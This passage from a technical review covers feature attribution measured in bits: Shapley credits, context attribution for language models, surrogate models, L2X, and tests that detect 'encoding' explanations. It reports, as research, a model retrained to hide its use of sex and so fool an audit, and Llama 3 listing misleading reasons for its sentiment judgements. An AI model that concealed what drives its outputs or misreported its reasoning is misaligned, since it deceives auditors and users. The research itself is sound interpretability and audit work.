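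The fairest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which use the same surrogate model and regression. SHAP-KL was clearly better on the ECGs, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other two tasks. In a further comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

These results don't directly test the class-specific score, because SHAP-S explains the probability of the predicted class, not its logarithm. The measure of success also favours distribution-aware methods. Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the labels, the best possible ranking on this measure minimises the average KL divergence from the full prediction. Even so, the advantage was small on two of the three clinical tasks.

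### When users want the reasons for one class

Users often have a particular class in mind. Jethani and colleagues accept that class-dependent methods are useful when the class is the same for every input. For example, a chemist with a model that predicts whether a molecule stops a bacterium from growing wants to know which parts of the molecule raise the predicted probability that it does. Parts that push this probability toward zero could also get high code-length credits, but they don't help the chemist design a drug.

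A doctor who asks "why pneumonia?" also needs signed credits for pneumonia, because the code-length credits would show which findings help predict the model's output, but not whether each finding points towards pneumonia or another disease.

Jethani and colleagues respond that a careful reader would also have to check the credits for every other class, which they consider a "significant—and perhaps unrealistic—cognitive burden". This worry is reasonable for a model with dozens of classes but much weaker for a model with two, because negative credits for one class already show the evidence for the other.

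The choice should therefore depend on how people will use the scores. Class-specific credits are better for questions about a named class, as long as the explanation also shows the strongest negative credits. The code-length score is safer for choosing a short extract that someone will read instead of the full input, because it penalises extracts that lead to the wrong probability.

### Language models: a whole response as the class

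Language models often answer questions using documents in their prompts. "Context attribution" methods estimate which parts of the prompt led to the response. Most keep the response fixed, remove parts of the prompt, and measure how the response's probability changes.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token based on everything before it. For a response r with tokens r₁ to r_L, the log probabilities add up:

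log₂ P(r|x_S) = Σ log₂ P(r_t | x_S, r₁, ..., r_{t−1})

This is the class-specific score. Every possible text is a class, the fixed response is the named class, and x_S is what remains of the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this sum for all or any part of the response. It divides the change caused by masking prompt tokens into signed credits that add up to the total change. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average per token instead, which doesn't affect the ranking for a given response.

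Calculating the full code-length score is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. But if the model samples its response from its own probabilities, the log probability of that response is a one-sample estimate of the score, and averaging over many sampled responses gives a better estimate. If the model instead picks the most likely token at each step, the log probability of the response is closer to the top-class score.

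ContextCite, a widely used method from 2024, removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response. A long response has a tiny probability, so its log-odds are almost equal to its log probability. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that a high score for a sentence means that removing the sentence makes the response less likely, not that the model attended to the sentence.

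#### A study using log probability

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score each prompt token by the log of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when that token is unknown. This is the "information difference" from 2008, applied to text. They treat a token as unknown by averaging over every token that could take its place rather than deleting it, and they weight each replacement by how well it fits the rest of the prompt according to the model.

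They tested eight small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts adapted from standard benchmarks. Words that gave the prompt its structure, such as "Sentence" and "Question", tended to get high scores. Except in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the tokens that scored near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe and a question about when it was launched. A small Llama model produced a garbled response, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. The most likely alternative came from the word "Sentence". When the researchers made that substitution, the model gave a more coherent response that began "The answer is 1997."

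This shows that a negative credit can help people improve a prompt, but seven prompts are too few to tell how often it would work. Like the information difference, the method can also miss information that appears in two places.

#### A study using a divergence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare whole distributions. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence from the context and recalculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position in the fixed response. It measures the change at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

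JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q

The score for a sentence is the sum over all positions. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings" from an encyclopedia article, removing the relevant sentence changed the probabilities most at the token "two".

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 440 questions from TyDi QA and 1,000 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These data sets mark the sentences that contain the answer. On MuSiQue, where the context averages 94 sentences, ARC-JSD ranked a correct sentence first more often than ContextCite and two other methods, with an average improvement of about 10.7%. It was also up to three times as fast.

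Li and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence over KL because KL becomes extremely large if removing a sentence leaves a token with almost no probability, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1 bit per position. In their tests, it also balanced accuracy and speed better than KL and three other measures.

The disadvantage is that this score has no sign. Removing either of the conflicting clues changes the prediction from 50/50 to 90/10, a divergence of 0.15 bits. Both clues get this score, which correctly shows that both matter but doesn't show that they point in opposite directions. A sentence that made the response less likely could rank as highly as one that supported it.

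#### What matters more than the choice of measure

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested ways to tell whether a disputed part of an answer came from the retrieved documents or from what the model had learned in training. For this task, measuring at the right token mattered more than the choice of formula. Comparing predictions with and without the documents at the disputed token gave an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at the same token did equally well, within statistical error. Using the likelihood of the whole sentence reduced the AUROC to 0.67, and methods that scored whole passages got 0.59 to 0.67.

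Both kinds of score can also be low for a passage that fully supports the answer, if the model had already learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models on some of the relevant material and comparing how ContextCite and three other methods ranked context passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

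Trinh and colleagues consider this change a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But the change is correct for a code-length score, because the receiver is the model itself, and a passage saves no bits if the model has already learned its content. Checking whether a document supports an answer requires a different test, such as comparing the two directly.

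## Estimating what a model would predict from part of its input

Computing the code-length score requires the subset prediction P(Y|x_S), but most models accept only complete inputs. To estimate this prediction, we have to choose what replaces the missing features, and that choice can greatly change the number of bits.

### Exact conditioning

As explained earlier, the laws of probability leave only one choice once we know how often each input occurs:

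P(Y|x_S) = E[ P(Y|X) | X_S = x_S ]

The direct way to calculate this is to find every row of the data that matches x on the features in S, run the model on those rows and average its outputs. This works when there are few possible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) used this method for a model that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs, which allow only 1,024 inputs.

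With more detailed data, hardly any rows match. Suppose one feature is a blood test measured so precisely that no two patients have the same result. Then the only matching row is the patient's own, so the average is the full prediction. The blood test would seem to determine the output by itself, even if it were irrelevant.

### Data averaging and reference points

Chen and colleagues describe two substitutes. In data averaging, we draw rows at random from the whole data set, regardless of x_S, replace their values for the known features with those from x, run the model on each result and average the outputs. The other substitute fills in the missing features from a single reference point and runs the model once. Chen and colleagues used this second method, which needs less computation, in their experiments, with padding for missing words and the average pixel value for missing pixels.

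*Explaining by Removing* sets out when these shortcuts are exact. Data averaging is exact if the features are independent, and filling in each feature's average is exact if the model is also linear. Filling in any other reference values would be exact if the missing features always had those values. A receiver who builds a code on that assumption is certain of values that x may not have, so the code can be infinitely long.

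The AND model at (1, 1), where the output is 1, shows how much the scores can change:

| Inputs | Method | No feature | a only | b only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b independent | Exact conditioning | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| a and b independent | Data averaging | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| a and b independent | Reference point (0, 0) | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| a and b independent | Reference point (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
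| b always copies a | Exact conditioning | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b always copies a | Data averaging | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With the reference point (0, 0), a receiver who knows that a = 1 runs the model on (1, 0). The model assigns probability 1 to output 0, so the actual output has no codeword of finite length. The credits are undefined, because calculating them requires subtracting infinity from infinity. Setting a minimum probability would avoid this, but the minimum would then determine the credits. Each input bit gets 4.98 bits of credit if the minimum is one in a thousand and 9.97 if it is one in a million.

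With the reference point (1, 1), filling in the missing bits always restores the original input, so every subset gets a perfect score and no bits are left to credit. In general, a feature that equals its reference value gets zero credit. If black pixels are the reference, a panda's black ears get no credit even when an image model uses them to recognise the panda.

Data averaging is safer. If x is one of the M rows averaged, the actual values of the missing features have a weight of at least 1/M, so those features can add at most log₂ M bits. There is no such limit if x is left out. For example, with independent bits and a = 1 known, ten random draws will all have b = 0 about once in a thousand tries, which makes the code length infinite.

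The last two rows of the table show where data averaging fails. If b always copies a, a receiver who learns that a = 1 also knows b, so exact conditioning scores a at 0. Data averaging pairs a = 1 with b = 0 half the time, although this input never occurs, so it scores a at −1. Both methods credit each feature with half a bit, because the two features are interchangeable. But data averaging wrongly implies that a receiver needs both features to predict the output.

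Training also does little to control how a model behaves on inputs that never occur. Suppose the reference value for each bit is its average, 1/2. One model multiplies its two inputs, a and b, to get the probability of output 1, and another outputs 1 whenever they add up to at least 1.5. Both compute AND correctly for all four real inputs. But if only a = 1 is known, the first gives output 1 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it a probability of 1, so their scores are −1 and 0.

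### Training a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a second model, g, that learns to make predictions from incomplete inputs. During training, a computer hides a random set of features behind a mask value that never occurs in the data, and the surrogate learns to match the original model's full prediction. This doesn't require true labels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train it to minimise

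E_X E_S [ KL( P(·|X) ‖ g(·|X_S) ) ]

The best possible surrogate gives the exact subset prediction. To see why, fix a subset S and its values x_S. The surrogate must make the same prediction for every input that shares these values. Each KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus the entropy of the full prediction, and g affects only the cross-entropy. Averaged over the matching inputs, the cross-entropy is

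Σ E[ P(y|X) | x_S ] log₂( 1/g(y|x_S) )

This is the expected code length when outcomes follow the exact subset prediction and the code was built for g. By Gibbs' inequality, it is shortest when g equals the exact subset prediction, so training a surrogate means searching for the shortest average code. The masks must be independent of the input, since otherwise the mask itself would carry information about the missing features.

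Frye and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two predictions instead. This has the same optimum, because the average is the single guess with the smallest mean squared error. The error on new inputs also shows how good a substitute is, as exact conditioning would give the lowest error possible. They compared data averaging, a surrogate, and a generative model that fills the gaps with values that are plausible given the known ones:

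| Data | Data averaging | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | not available |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | not available |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | not available |

The surrogate was the most accurate on all four data sets, and on the drug data its accuracy was close to the best possible. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model. But the generative model can be reused for any model trained on the same data, while each model needs its own surrogate.

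Squared error gives little weight to some errors that greatly affect code length. Estimating a probability as 0.0001 instead of 0.01 barely changes the squared error but makes the codeword 6.6 bits longer. A better test would be to hide random features in new inputs and compare the methods' average code lengths, since the method with the shortest average is closest to exact conditioning.

Another option is to train a separate model for every subset of features. Frye and colleagues did this for the drug data, training 1,024 models, and the importance values agreed with those from exact conditioning. The number of models doubles with each extra feature, so this is feasible only for inputs with few features.

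Watson and colleagues compared several ways of filling in missing features on simulated data with four features, using an entropy score for which they knew the correct Shapley values. No method was best in every case. When the features were correlated, methods that took the correlations into account tended to do better.

### Why the probabilities must be averaged first

Computing the score requires averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the missing features before taking the logarithm. This order is easy to get wrong because standard Shapley software can explain any function of the input, and it does so by averaging that function's values over the missing features. If the function is a code length, the software averages logarithms instead of probabilities.

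In the two-clue example, a receiver with no clues gives each class a probability of 1/2, so the code length is 1 bit. If the clues agree and we instead average the code lengths for every possible pair of clues, we get 2.79 bits, although one binary digit is always enough to choose between two classes. The total credit would rise from 0.905 to 2.70 bits. This is wrong because each of those code lengths comes from a code for one particular pair of clues, and a receiver with no clues can't tell which code to use.

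Averaging logarithms never gives a higher score than taking the logarithm of the average, and usually gives a lower one. Watson and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.5 that, for the two entropy scores described earlier, the difference is the information in the missing features. For AND with independent bits a and b, when a = 1, the difference is the 1 bit that b would provide.

A weaker form of this error remains even when the order is right. If we average only a few random draws, the estimated probability is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The low estimates lengthen the code more than the high ones shorten it, so on average we overestimate the code length.

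### Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

Researchers disagree about whether exact conditioning is even the right target. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to it with the example of a model that ignores one of its features. Suppose the model outputs a and never uses b, but b always copies a. The table compares it with the AND model at (1, 1), where both have a base rate of 1/2:

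| Model | Method | Score, a only | Score, b only | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a | Exact conditioning | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs a | Data averaging | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a AND b | Exact conditioning | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a AND b | Data averaging | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Janzing and colleagues argue that b should get no credit in the first model. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it by hand and leave the others alone. This breaks the link between that input and the others, so the others should follow their usual distribution, without conditioning. On this view, data averaging is the correct method, and trying to improve it by conditioning is a mistake.

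They supported this with experiments on linear models. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its value minus its average, and data averaging came closer to this than conditioning did. But for a linear model, data averaging gives exactly this formula, so the result follows from the definition and doesn't show that data averaging is the better method.

Frye and colleagues take the opposite side. The two models in the table make the same prediction for every input that can occur, so any difference between their explanations must come from impossible inputs. To show how someone could exploit this, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to keep its output the same when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new model was just as accurate and agreed with the old one on more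 than 98.5% of the data. Data averaging gave sex an importance of zero in the new model, but conditioning gave similar explanations for both models. A company could use this trick to get a biased model through an audit.

Their other main test used artificial data with 20 features. In normal rows, all 20 values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In 1% of rows, the first five were close to the opposite value, and the model had to detect these outliers. A correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Data averaging failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise in the data, and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditioning made far fewer errors. Data averaging did worse because it combines values from different rows, which creates new outliers that the model reacts to.

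Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between data averaging and conditioning depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from data averaging than with rankings from conditioning, because conditioning also credits correlated features that the model doesn't use, and changing those doesn't affect the prediction.

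The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning found more of the 40 than data averaging did. The model tended to use one gene from each correlated group, and conditioning also assigned importance to the others. Data averaging did about as well with a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the calculations for conditioning took six hours.

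### Which side the code requires

The code-length score must reflect the data distribution, because its receiver is assumed to know how often different inputs occur and to predict the output as well as possible from the known features. This requires exact conditioning on those features.

Data averaging also produces a code that the receiver can decode, but it ignores what the known features reveal about the missing ones. If q is its subset prediction, the code is on average KL( P(·|x_S) ‖ q ) bits longer than necessary for inputs that share x_S. For example, if the model computes a AND b, and b always equals a, the code is 1 bit longer than necessary when a = 1 and no longer than necessary when a = 0. The score therefore no longer measures how much the known features reveal about the output, and its average is no longer tied to mutual information.

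*Explaining by Removing* likewise finds precise information-theoretic meanings only under exact conditioning. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with exact conditioning but calculate it by averaging over data. They acknowledge that the results therefore reflect the information in each feature less and the model's mechanism more.

Exact conditioning can assign bits to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues give an example with health survey data, although their scores weren't in bits. They trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditioning gave it credit and reduced the credit of the others. This is useful for an auditor who wants to know whether a model's output reveals a sensitive attribute that the developers left out. Data averaging is better for a loan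 applicant who wants to know what to change, because conditioning would mislead them.

### FastSHAP's comparison

Like FastSHAP-KL, FastSHAP produces credits with a neural network, which it trains without precomputed Shapley values. It picks random inputs, classes and subsets of features, and adjusts the network so that the credits of the features in each subset add up to that subset's score minus the score of the empty set.

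Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues tested FastSHAP on bank marketing data with a surrogate, data averaging and a reference point. In each case, other estimators needed at least 200 model evaluations per input to match its accuracy, and sometimes nearly 1,000. So FastSHAP works well with any of the three, but the test doesn't show which is best.

Their image experiments are more informative on that point. They ran KernelSHAP twice, once with missing pixels set to zero and once with a surrogate. They then kept or removed the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 images and measured how often a separate judging model still chose the original model's top class. The figures are averages over all shares kept or removed, from 0% to 100% of the image. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

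| Method | CIFAR-10, parts kept (higher is better) | CIFAR-10, parts removed (lower is better) | Imagenette, parts kept (higher is better) | Imagenette, parts removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FastSHAP, surrogate | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The surrogate improved KernelSHAP on all four measures. But the model used for evaluation was also trained on randomly masked images, which favours explanations based on a surrogate. The credits were also for class probabilities, not bits. A bad substitute can change a probability by at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can change a code length, so the choice of substitute probably matters more for the code-length score.

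Training the surrogate took about six hours for CIFAR-10 and 73 minutes for Imagenette. For Imagenette, the surrogate cut the time KernelSHAP needed to explain 1,000 images from about 18 hours to 10 hours. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in under three seconds, after about 12 hours of training for CIFAR-10 and two and a half for Imagenette.

### Work from 2026

Researchers still disagree about conditioning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the treatment of missing features as often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Other researchers want to include causal relationships among the features, as in *cc-Shapley* (2026), "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context".

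Language models can also fill the gaps, because they can estimate which words are likely to belong there. Shilpika and colleagues used this in their study of prompt tokens to approximate exact conditioning for one missing token at a time. But Shapley values also require predictions with many tokens missing at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ways to fill two gaps, so any practical method would have to sample them.

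## Choosing the subset with the shortest code, and information hidden in the choice

The code-length score can be used to choose which features an explanation shows, by picking the k features that give the shortest expected code for each input. Chen and colleagues based L2X, the method in *Learning to Explain*, on this rule. But an explainer needs the whole input to pick the features, so its choice can reveal information about the features it leaves out.

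### The theorem behind L2X

An explainer is a rule that picks k features for every input, possibly at random. L2X looks for the explainer that maximises I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output. According to the paper's main theorem, this explainer picks

S*(x) = the subset of k features with the smallest E[ log₂(1/P(Y|x_S)) ]

where Y comes from the full prediction. The theorem also states the converse: apart from ties, any explainer that reaches the maximum must pick S*(x) for almost every input.

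The proof has three steps:

1. For each x, S*(x) has the highest code-length score of any subset of k features. An explainer that picks at random gets an average of such scores, which cannot be higher.
2. Averaging over all inputs preserves this inequality, so no explainer has a higher average score than S*.
3. Adding the entropy H(Y), which is the same for every explainer, turns each average score into a mutual information.

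The converse holds by the same reasoning, because an explainer that picks a worse subset with positive probability has a strictly lower average.

The third step relies on the equation I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[ log₂ P(Y|X_S) ], which is correct if S is the same for every input. If S depends on x, the equation assumes that the choice of S gives the receiver no additional information about the output.

### How L2X learns to select features

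Finding S*(x) directly is impractical because there are about 10¹⁷ ways to pick 10 words from a 231-word review, and each would need its own subset prediction. L2X instead trains two neural networks together, a selector that picks the features and a predictor, g, that estimates the output from them.

The predictor approximates the unknown probabilities, so its code is never shorter on average than the ideal one. H(Y) minus the average length of g's code is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, called a variational bound. Training adjusts both networks to raise this bound.

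Picking a feature is a yes-or-no decision, so it has no gradient for training to follow. Chen and colleagues get around this with a method called the Gumbel-softmax trick:

1. The selector gives every feature a weight.
2. The computer adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights and rescales the results, so that one feature gets a value near 1 and the others get values near 0.
3. It repeats this k times and keeps each feature's largest value. This gives a mask with at most k values near 1.
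4. It multiplies the input by the mask, passes the result to the predictor, and adjusts both networks to shorten the expected code for the full prediction.

Training requires the model's predictions but no true labels. Afterwards, one pass through the selector ranks all the features of an input, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of model evaluations.

In a test on IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, L2X selected ten words from each review and padding replaced the rest. The model under study, a convolutional network, then chose the same class as for the full review 90.8% of the time. Crowdworkers who saw only the ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of 500 reviews. For a second model, L2X selected one sentence per review. That model chose the same class as for the full review 84.9% of the time, and people who saw only the sentence agreed with it 77.4% of the time. In images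 of handwritten 3s and 8s, four of the 49 patches were enough for 95.8% agreement.

Agreement was slightly higher when human readers saw the ten words than when they saw complete reviews, for which an earlier study had found 83.3% agreement. This may be because the selector takes the whole review as input and can choose words that support the model's prediction.

L2X also did well on the artificial data set described at the start, where the first feature determines which four others matter. But Chen and colleagues measured success by the median rank of the five relevant features. A method that ranks the other four at the top and the first feature last would still get a perfect median.

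### When the choice is a message

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give an example with three independent fair bits, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the output equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. The explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c.

Suppose the receiver sees that a = 1. According to the subset prediction, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output is 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. But the explanation shows a only when c = 1, so the correct probability is 0.9. A receiver who knows how the explanation works can infer c from the choice and use the better code.

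| What the receiver sees | Probability given to the likelier output | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always c | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always a | 0.7 on average | −0.881 |
| The relevant bit, ignoring the choice | 0.7 | −0.637 |
| The relevant bit, using the choice | 0.9 | −0.469 |
| The relevant bit and c | 0.9 | −0.469 |

Puli and colleagues give the first and third scores as −0.69 and −0.44 nats. The conversion to bits, the other rows, and the consequences for the theorem below are further calculations from the same probabilities.

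The third score is the code-length score: 0.9 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.637. Since H(Y) is 1 bit, the theorem's equation gives a mutual information of 0.363 bits. A receiver who uses the choice actually gets 0.531 bits. The complete equation is

I(S, X_S; Y) = H(Y) + average code-length score + E[ KL( P(Y|x_S, S chosen) ‖ P(Y|x_S) ) ]

The theorem omits the last term, which is the information in the choice of subset and is 0.168 bits here. The term is zero if the choice adds no information beyond the values shown, and positive otherwise.

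This omission can change which explainer is best. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when two fair bits differ, and an explainer may show only one of them. Either bit alone leaves the prediction at 50/50, so every explainer has an average score of −1 and is equally good under the theorem. But an explainer that shows the first bit when the output is 1 and the second when it is 0 reveals the output completely through its choice of bit, while one that always shows the first bit reveals nothing about the output.

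The rule S* still maximises the average number of bits saved by a receiver who ignores how the explainer chose the subset. L2X's training has a different objective, because its predictor can also learn from which features are missing. In the three-bit example, the best predictor reaches −0.469 rather than −0.637. Training the two networks together therefore rewards the selector for sending information through its choices.

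### Recognising a digit from one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how much information the choice of features can hide. The paper studied L2X and INVASE. Like L2X, INVASE trains a selector and a predictor together, but it penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing k.

They proved that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, then the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature. The selector computes the class and encodes it in the position of the selected feature. A handwritten digit in the MNIST data set has 784 pixels, so showing one pixel or none allows 785 different messages, whatever the pixel's colour, and only ten are needed. Showing two pixels allows more than 300,000 messages, which is enough to encode detailed probabilities as well.

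To detect this, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a surrogate model trained on randomly masked inputs. Because the masks are random, EVAL-X cannot learn how a selector encodes information in its choice of inputs. Their selection method, REAL-X, trains its selector against a predictor that is also trained on randomly masked inputs. As a control, BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

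For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the accuracy of a model given the whole image.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with only one pixel per image. Under EVAL-X, the same pixels gave 11.4%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give. BASE-X also did much worse than REAL-X under EVAL-X, so the optimisation technique doesn't explain REAL-X's advantage.

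A selector can also leave out a "control-flow feature", which determines which other features matter, like c in the three-bit example. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a penalty favours this omission when each case uses a different set of features, because the case can then be inferred from the set. They tested this on three artificial data sets with 11 features each, where the sign of the eleventh feature determined which of the others affected the label. The table shows how often each method selected the eleventh feature.

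| Data set | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Second | 100% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Third | 100% | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. On the first data set, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

EVAL-X is somewhat biased towards REAL-X, since both use predictors trained with random masks. The researchers therefore also trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets in every artificial data set. REAL-X still ranked first on all three data sets.

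The last test used chest X-rays, half of them from patients with enlarged hearts. All four methods were 74% to 75% accurate with their own predictors. EVAL-X was 70.3% accurate on REAL-X's selections but only 52% to 54% accurate on the others', which is close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, with 1 being best. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Two radiologists are a small panel, but the gap is large, and their judgement doesn't depend on EVAL-X.

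### What makes an explanation encoding

Puli and colleagues turned these examples into a general definition. An explanation method is "encoding" if, for some of the explanations it produces, knowing that it chose the subset S changes the probabilities of the output even when we already know the values x_S. This is a different sense of "encoding" from turning an outcome into bits.

An explanation is encoding only if the values shown leave some doubt about whether the explainer would choose S, and resolving that doubt helps to predict the output. Always showing the same features fails the first condition, and choosing features by an unrelated coin flip fails the second.

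In one of their examples, an explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is evidence about pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown. Adding c to the explanation in the three-bit example removes the encoding, because the reader can then see why it shows a or b.

The definition also covers explanations that show the features with the highest Shapley values. When c = 1 in the three-bit example, the code-length credits are 0.41 bits for a, 0.15 for b and −0.03 for c if a and b are equal. If they differ, the credits are 0.49, −0.27 and 0.31. Bit a has the highest credit in both cases, and b has the highest when c = 0, so showing only the top feature produces the same encoding explanation. The scores behind these credits are correct, because each one applies to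 a fixed subset. The encoding comes from using the credits to decide which features to show.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a test of explanations a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR and FRESH, two popular tests, aren't even weak detectors. They remove the selected features and check whether the rest still predict the output. In the three-bit example, removing a when c = 1 leaves only b and c, which carry no information about the output, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score.

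The EVAL-X score is the average log probability of the output given x_S. If the outputs come from the model, this is the average code-length score. Its maximum is −H(Y|X), which an explanation reaches only if the subset prediction equals the full prediction for almost every input. The choice of subset then adds no information about the output, so EVAL-X is a weak detector.

It isn't a strong detector because few explanations reach the maximum. If an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding explanation scores −0.637, while always showing c scores −1. Puli and colleagues prove that no one-bit explanation scores higher than the encoding one. The size limit causes the problem, since a two-bit explanation could include c and reach −0.469.

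This also affects REAL-X, which maximises the same kind of score. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature in a simulation similar to the three-bit example, it gave the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor separately stops the predictor from learning a private code, but the selector can still leave out a control-flow feature.

STRIPE-X adds a penalty for encoding:

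STRIPE-X = average code-length score − α × φ

Here φ, called ENCODE-METER, is the average mutual information between the output and whether the explainer chooses S, given the values x_S. It is zero for non-encoding explanations and positive for all others. In the three-bit example, φ is 0.147 bits, so any α above about 2.5 lowers the encoding explanation's score below −1.

The proof compares both kinds of explanation with −H(Y), the score of an explanation that provides no information about Y. A non-encoding explanation scores, on average, −H(Y) plus the information it provides, so its average score is never below −H(Y). An encoding explanation scores at most −H(Y|X) − αφ, which is below −H(Y) if α is greater than I(X;Y)/φ.

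The required α depends on the explanation and grows without limit as φ approaches zero, so no single value is enough for every possible encoding explanation. Puli and colleagues used 20 throughout, which worked for all their known examples.

They tested the scores on images that combined a coloured area with two pictures of cats or dogs. The colour determined which picture set the label. These are their results converted to bits, with −H(Y) at −1:

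| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant picture | No | −0.49 | −0.55 |
| Always the bottom picture | No | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Only the relevant picture | Yes | −0.59 | −1.26 |
| The patch whose prediction is closest to the full one | Yes | −0.59 | −1.88 |
| One of two colour patches, depending on the label | Yes | −1.00 | −8.58 |

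EVAL-X scores two of the encoding explanations higher than always showing the bottom picture. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −1. REAL-X, restricted to one patch, showed only the relevant picture for every image in the data set.

Strong detection can be too demanding, because it ranks a feature that reveals nothing above a useful explanation that leaves out one control-flow feature. STRIPE-X is better for checking whether an explanation is encoding than for deciding which of two explanations helps a reader more.

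### A test on a language model's explanations

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to check explanations written by Meta's language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the two adjectives. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the movie.

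Llama 3 was prompted to judge the sentiment and list the words it had used. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that described the film but not the ending. A reader would conclude that only the adjective mattered.

The five most common selections covered 8,136 reviews. Their average EVAL-X score was −0.497 nats, or −0.72 bits. This is better than the score from knowing nothing, so EVAL-X alone does not reveal the encoding. But φ was 0.114 nats, or 0.16 bits. This lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78 nats, or −4.0 bits, which is below the −1 bit minimum for a non-encoding explanation.

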